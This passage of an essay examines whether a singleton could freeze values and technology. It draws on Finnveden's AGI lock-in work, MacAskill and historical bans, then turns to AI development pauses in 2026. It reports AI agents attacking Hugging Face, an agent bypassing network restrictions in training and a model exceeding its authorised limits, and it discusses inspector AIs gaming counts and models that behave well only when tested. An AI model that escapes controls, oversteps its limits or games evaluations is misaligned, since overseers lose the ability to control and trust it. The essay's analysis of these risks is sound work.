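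AI enforcers might also be more loyal than human ones. They would not need a salary or want to leave a fortune to their children. The government could test them in thousands of simulated situations and regularly restore them to a version it had already checked. It could also have several AIs vote on important decisions. If each of eleven AIs independently had a 10% chance of having drifted from the original values, the chance that a majority had drifted would be about 0.03%.

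That calculation depends heavily on the AIs changing independently. If all eleven read the same persuasive argument, they may all change their minds together, and a vote then gives no protection. Finnveden and his co-authors recognise that drift can arise from learning as well as from random errors. They suggest briefing copies of the original mind in different ways and letting them debate, with less-informed copies supervising better-informed ones. If the copies still could not agree, a cautious government could pick a safe option and keep its AIs away from whatever caused the disagreement.

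Rebellion usually succeeds when soldiers or officials refuse to defend the government. If loyal AIs did all the essential work, nobody else's refusal would matter, and the government could have an AI watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips, which by one estimate could match or exceed the computing speed of a human brain. Watching one person around the clock would then cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has reportedly fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If that trend continued, the cost after ten years would be between about $300 and $15,000 a year.

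Surveillance looks more burdensome for digital minds than for people. If every digital mind needed a watcher as large as itself, half of all hardware would go to surveillance, no matter how cheap hardware became. A singleton would need a way to inspect minds that used much less hardware, or would have to watch only a sample and miss more violations.

Finnveden and his co-authors are confident about preserving information and suppressing rebellion, but less so about keeping AIs' values fixed. They also assume that people have solved at least a simple version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AIs reliably pursue the goals people intend. A dominant government would face an easier version because it could ban faster, less trustworthy AIs and check its own by slow, expensive methods. Holden Karnofsky had earlier relied on a similar idea of permanent stability, and in *Weak point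 in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* fills in many of the missing details, though nobody has tested them together.

### MacAskill on lasting influence

A more general objection is that history has always been in flux, so nothing anyone does now can predictably affect the distant future. MacAskill replies that past change is weak evidence that change will continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. Death, new inventions and competition between countries have kept societies changing, and advanced technology could reduce or end each of them.

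He also argues that a government doesn't need a permanent solution from the start. A ruler who can hold power for ten years may use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the chance of losing power is 10% in the first term and halves in every later one. The chance of holding power forever is then

$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times \cdots \approx 0.81$$

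If the risk stayed at 10% per term, the ruler would almost certainly lose power eventually, even if each term were longer than the last. The argument therefore works only if the risk falls fast enough from one term to the next. The Ming and Tokugawa governments each ruled for more than 250 years and never reduced their risk that fast, although they had none of the technology MacAskill has in mind.

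A future government might not need a large police force. MacAskill thinks that because most new minds would be digital, a ruler could design most of the population to have values that made them content with the regime. This could reduce the demand for copying. A mind with no wish to copy itself would have no reason to smuggle copies, and a gap in enforcement would matter less if hardly anyone wanted to exploit it. Bostrom's difficulty would remain, because some people alive today want to copy themselves and would have to be stopped or persuaded not to do it.

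MacAskill's historical evidence mostly shows that rulers try to eliminate rivals' values, but one of his examples is a purge that worked. Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, in 1209. It killed about 200,000 of them over twenty years, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The authorities kept persecuting Cathars after the crusade, so this horrifying campaign was a purge followed by a standing penalty, the combination that works best according to the formula.

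He is not confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in how valuable the future will be falls by about a third this century, mostly because of causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. His estimate concerns how much could become settled. A world might have a permanent constitution without an end to selection among its inhabitants, or the reverse.

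### Adapting to the rules

In the historical cases, people often got around restrictions while staying within some version of the rules, which is harder to stop than open smuggling. Amish builders got mobile phones accepted by treating them as another kind of work telephone. Basel's merchants avoided the urban guilds by sending silk to villages. Officials in Guangdong taxed foreign trade that the rules of the dynasty's founder had been meant to prevent.

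Digital minds and their owners would have many ways to obey a law while defeating its purpose. If a government taxed minds that rented outside modules, companies could merge the modules and call the result one mind. If it required every mind to have leisure, a company might build one whose leisure lasted a thousandth of a second each day. The fastest-growing legal arrangement would spread even if everyone obeyed the law.

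A stored copy of a founder could reject the one-millisecond holiday as an obvious trick, but it would have more trouble with a case the founder had never imagined, such as a partly conscious group of minds that shared most of its memories. Finnveden and his co-authors note that the most cautious government could avoid such questions by halting technological and philosophical progress. Rules would then be easier to apply because new kinds of cases would stop arising, but the result comes close to the static society Bostrom wants to avoid.

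Bostrom suggests a less drastic method, which he calls a safety pact. Before a mind changes itself, it gives a trusted copy the power to reverse the change if the copy thinks it was a mistake. An Amish district does something similar when it lets a few members try a device before deciding whether to keep it. Both methods depend on being able to reverse the change. A safety pact would not help if the changed mind had already made thousands of copies of itself, or if every competitor had made the same change and going back would be ruinous.

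Adaptation can also help a freeze last. The Amish have preserved their ban on cars partly by allowing hired drivers, and a singleton that could not adapt at all might provoke more resistance. Finnveden and his co-authors say a government could be stable against everything except approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. It would be difficult to tell real reflection from pressure by minds that stood to gain from the change.

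Selection on values could weaken even without strict enforcement. If AIs were equally good at practical tasks whatever their ultimate goals, a mind that loved music could hire workers as capable as those of a mind that loved only growth. It would still grow more slowly if it spent more of its income on music and less on expansion, so equal ability would reduce $s$, the growth-rate advantage of the single-minded, but wouldn't necessarily bring it to zero.

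### Selection among the enforcers

The enforcers in this plan are digital minds, and the government has to decide which of them to copy. Even if they have none of the greed of Ming coastal officials, the government could still reward the wrong behaviour. If it copies the inspectors that report the most deletions, over time it will get more inspectors that are good at reporting deletions, and some may reach high counts by choosing easy targets or exaggerating.

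Frequent resets are the natural answer because they remove inheritance, one of Lewontin's three conditions for selection. An inspector that is reset every evening can't pass on bad habits or anything it has learned about smugglers. Hanson raises this loss of learning as an objection to Shulman's superorganisms, and here the banned minds would keep learning in the meantime.

The government could let its inspectors learn for longer and test them more often, but it would have to trade some stability for competence. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that a dominant government might choose AIs with more stable goals over the best available. It might then have to stop anyone else from developing more capable ones. Tokugawa Japan was in a very similar position, since its stability depended partly on nobody having a better gun, but a world government would have no foreign rivals who could bring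 better technology from outside.

None of the historical freezes covered the whole world. Japan and the ribbon loom therefore can't show how a ban would fare without foreign competitors, but it is also true that no freeze has succeeded on the required scale. The Ming ban is more relevant because the emperor's own subjects and officials gradually weakened it. A singleton would need to solve that internal problem, and if it failed, no other country would have preserved an alternative.

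### How people use history in arguments about AI

Many writers on AI have drawn lessons from these cases, usually about regulation or a pause in development. A 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, received more than 33,000 signatures. Human Progress, a website that promotes optimism about economic and technological change, published a response that used Ming China as a warning. According to the article, the dynasty let Europe overtake China by choosing stability over innovation, restricting sea trade and burning Zheng He's fleet, and a pause on AI could similarly set the United States back by decades.

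The article treats the ban on private sea trade (the haijin) and the end of the state voyages as parts of one policy, although Zheng He sailed while the ban was in force. It also overstates the ban's effect. Chinese merchants were trading illegally on a large scale by the 1540s, and the court licensed much of the trade in 1567, so the ban can hardly have kept China away from the sea until the Opium Wars. The Ming case shows that a restriction can far outlast its original purpose, but it can't show what a six-month pause would do, because the haijin had no end date and became ancestral law.

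Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, thinks slowing AI would be "unwise and nearly impossible". He expects competition between countries, and governments' desperate need for economic growth, to keep development going. He cites the samurai, skilled swordsmen who he says were no match for conscripts with rifles, as an example of how quickly a new technology can destroy a group's place in society. But samurai had used guns for three centuries, and many of them fought with imported rifles in 1868. The 1873 law that conscripted other men did at least as much to end their position. Carvalho's own figures on chip production also suggest that slowing AI might be easier than he thinks, because governments would need to control only a few companies.

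His proposed remedies would work against a singleton. He wants several democratic countries to develop their own AI systems so that no company or government can dominate the rest. This would protect people against one kind of tyranny, but it would preserve the competition between powers that Bostrom wants to end. Choosing between the two approaches depends on whether permanent global tyranny or permanent global competition is the greater danger, and the historical cases offer little evidence on that.

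Frey uses economic history to warn that centralised control could hold back AI, because new ideas come from many people trying different approaches. As evidence that larger models were not enough, he noted that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5% on the ARC test of reasoning. That example is now out of date, since the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% on the original version of the test. Frey may still be right about central control. But his warning is encouraging for someone who wants to stop a technology, because it suggests that a central authority could do so without finding every inventor.

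AI Impacts draws a more hopeful lesson from nuclear power and other technologies that people have held back. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that American regulators nearly stopped the building of new reactors without a worldwide police state, and the rest of the economy carried on. Some critics of an AI ban argue that it would eventually require such a state, because research would move to permissive countries and become possible on a home computer. But research tends to depend on a few cities with skilled people and investors, and when regulation breaks up one of these clusters, it often does not reappear elsewhere.

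AI Impacts' evidence is a good answer to the claim that every effective ban leads to tyranny. However, it mostly covers pauses of around 50 years, and AI Impacts considers it useful for judging a 100-year pause but much weaker for a 1,000-year one. AI Impacts also acknowledges that the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and continued to develop them. Digital minds would be harder to restrain once they existed, because a smuggler could copy one without repeating the research. A narrow ban is therefore most likely to work before anyone has built what it forbids, but selection among digital minds becomes a problem only after they exist.

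AI Impacts thinks that to last for centuries, an institution has to persuade each new generation to keep it, and that force alone isn't enough. The Amish are a good example of an institution that lasts through persuasion. If MacAskill is right that rulers could design their successors' values, persuasion might become unnecessary, and the Amish would be a poor guide to how such a regime would last.

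### The AI pauses of 2026

A recent decision by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a small test of the outside-rival problem. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is what the theory predicts, because a company that stops alone may lose customers and influence to others without making the world any safer.

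OpenAI nevertheless paused some of its work that summer. In July, a large group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training.

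In September OpenAI announced a broader pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an agent that got around network restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that gave them access to tools. It set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

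These pauses show that competition doesn't always prevent a company from stopping on its own. They are consistent with the theory, because an AI that breaks into other companies' computers also endangers its developer's business, which made continuing less profitable, at least for a while. Rivals also kept going. On 30 September, days after OpenAI's announcement, Google unveiled a new leading model, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). A few weeks of restraint by one company can't show what it would do if the delay lasted for years.

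The companies' leaders seem to understand the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match that commitment. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said he would never "stifle" AI.

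Cologne and Augsburg were in a similar position when they asked for an imperial ban on the ribbon loom, because they could not restrain weavers in other towns. As with the guilds, a rule that covered everyone might also protect established producers from newcomers, so what the leading AI companies would gain from one is worth examining. Their safety concerns may still be sincere, and a rule that served their interests could still reduce a real danger. As of early October 2026, the main developers had no binding agreement to slow down.

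An agreement to stop all training would prevent new variants, but selection would continue among existing AIs because customers would still choose which ones to use. Suppose two models start with equal numbers of copies, and one grows 1% a day faster because it is cheaper. After a year-long pause in training, it would make up about 97% of the total, although neither model had changed. Only controls on copying or on access to hardware would stop this.

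A training pause can also be a form of selection. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The company decided which variant would multiply, the kind of breeding Boudry recommends. This can favour safer models if the tests measure what people care about, but it favours models that are good at passing tests if a model can recognise a test and behave well only then.
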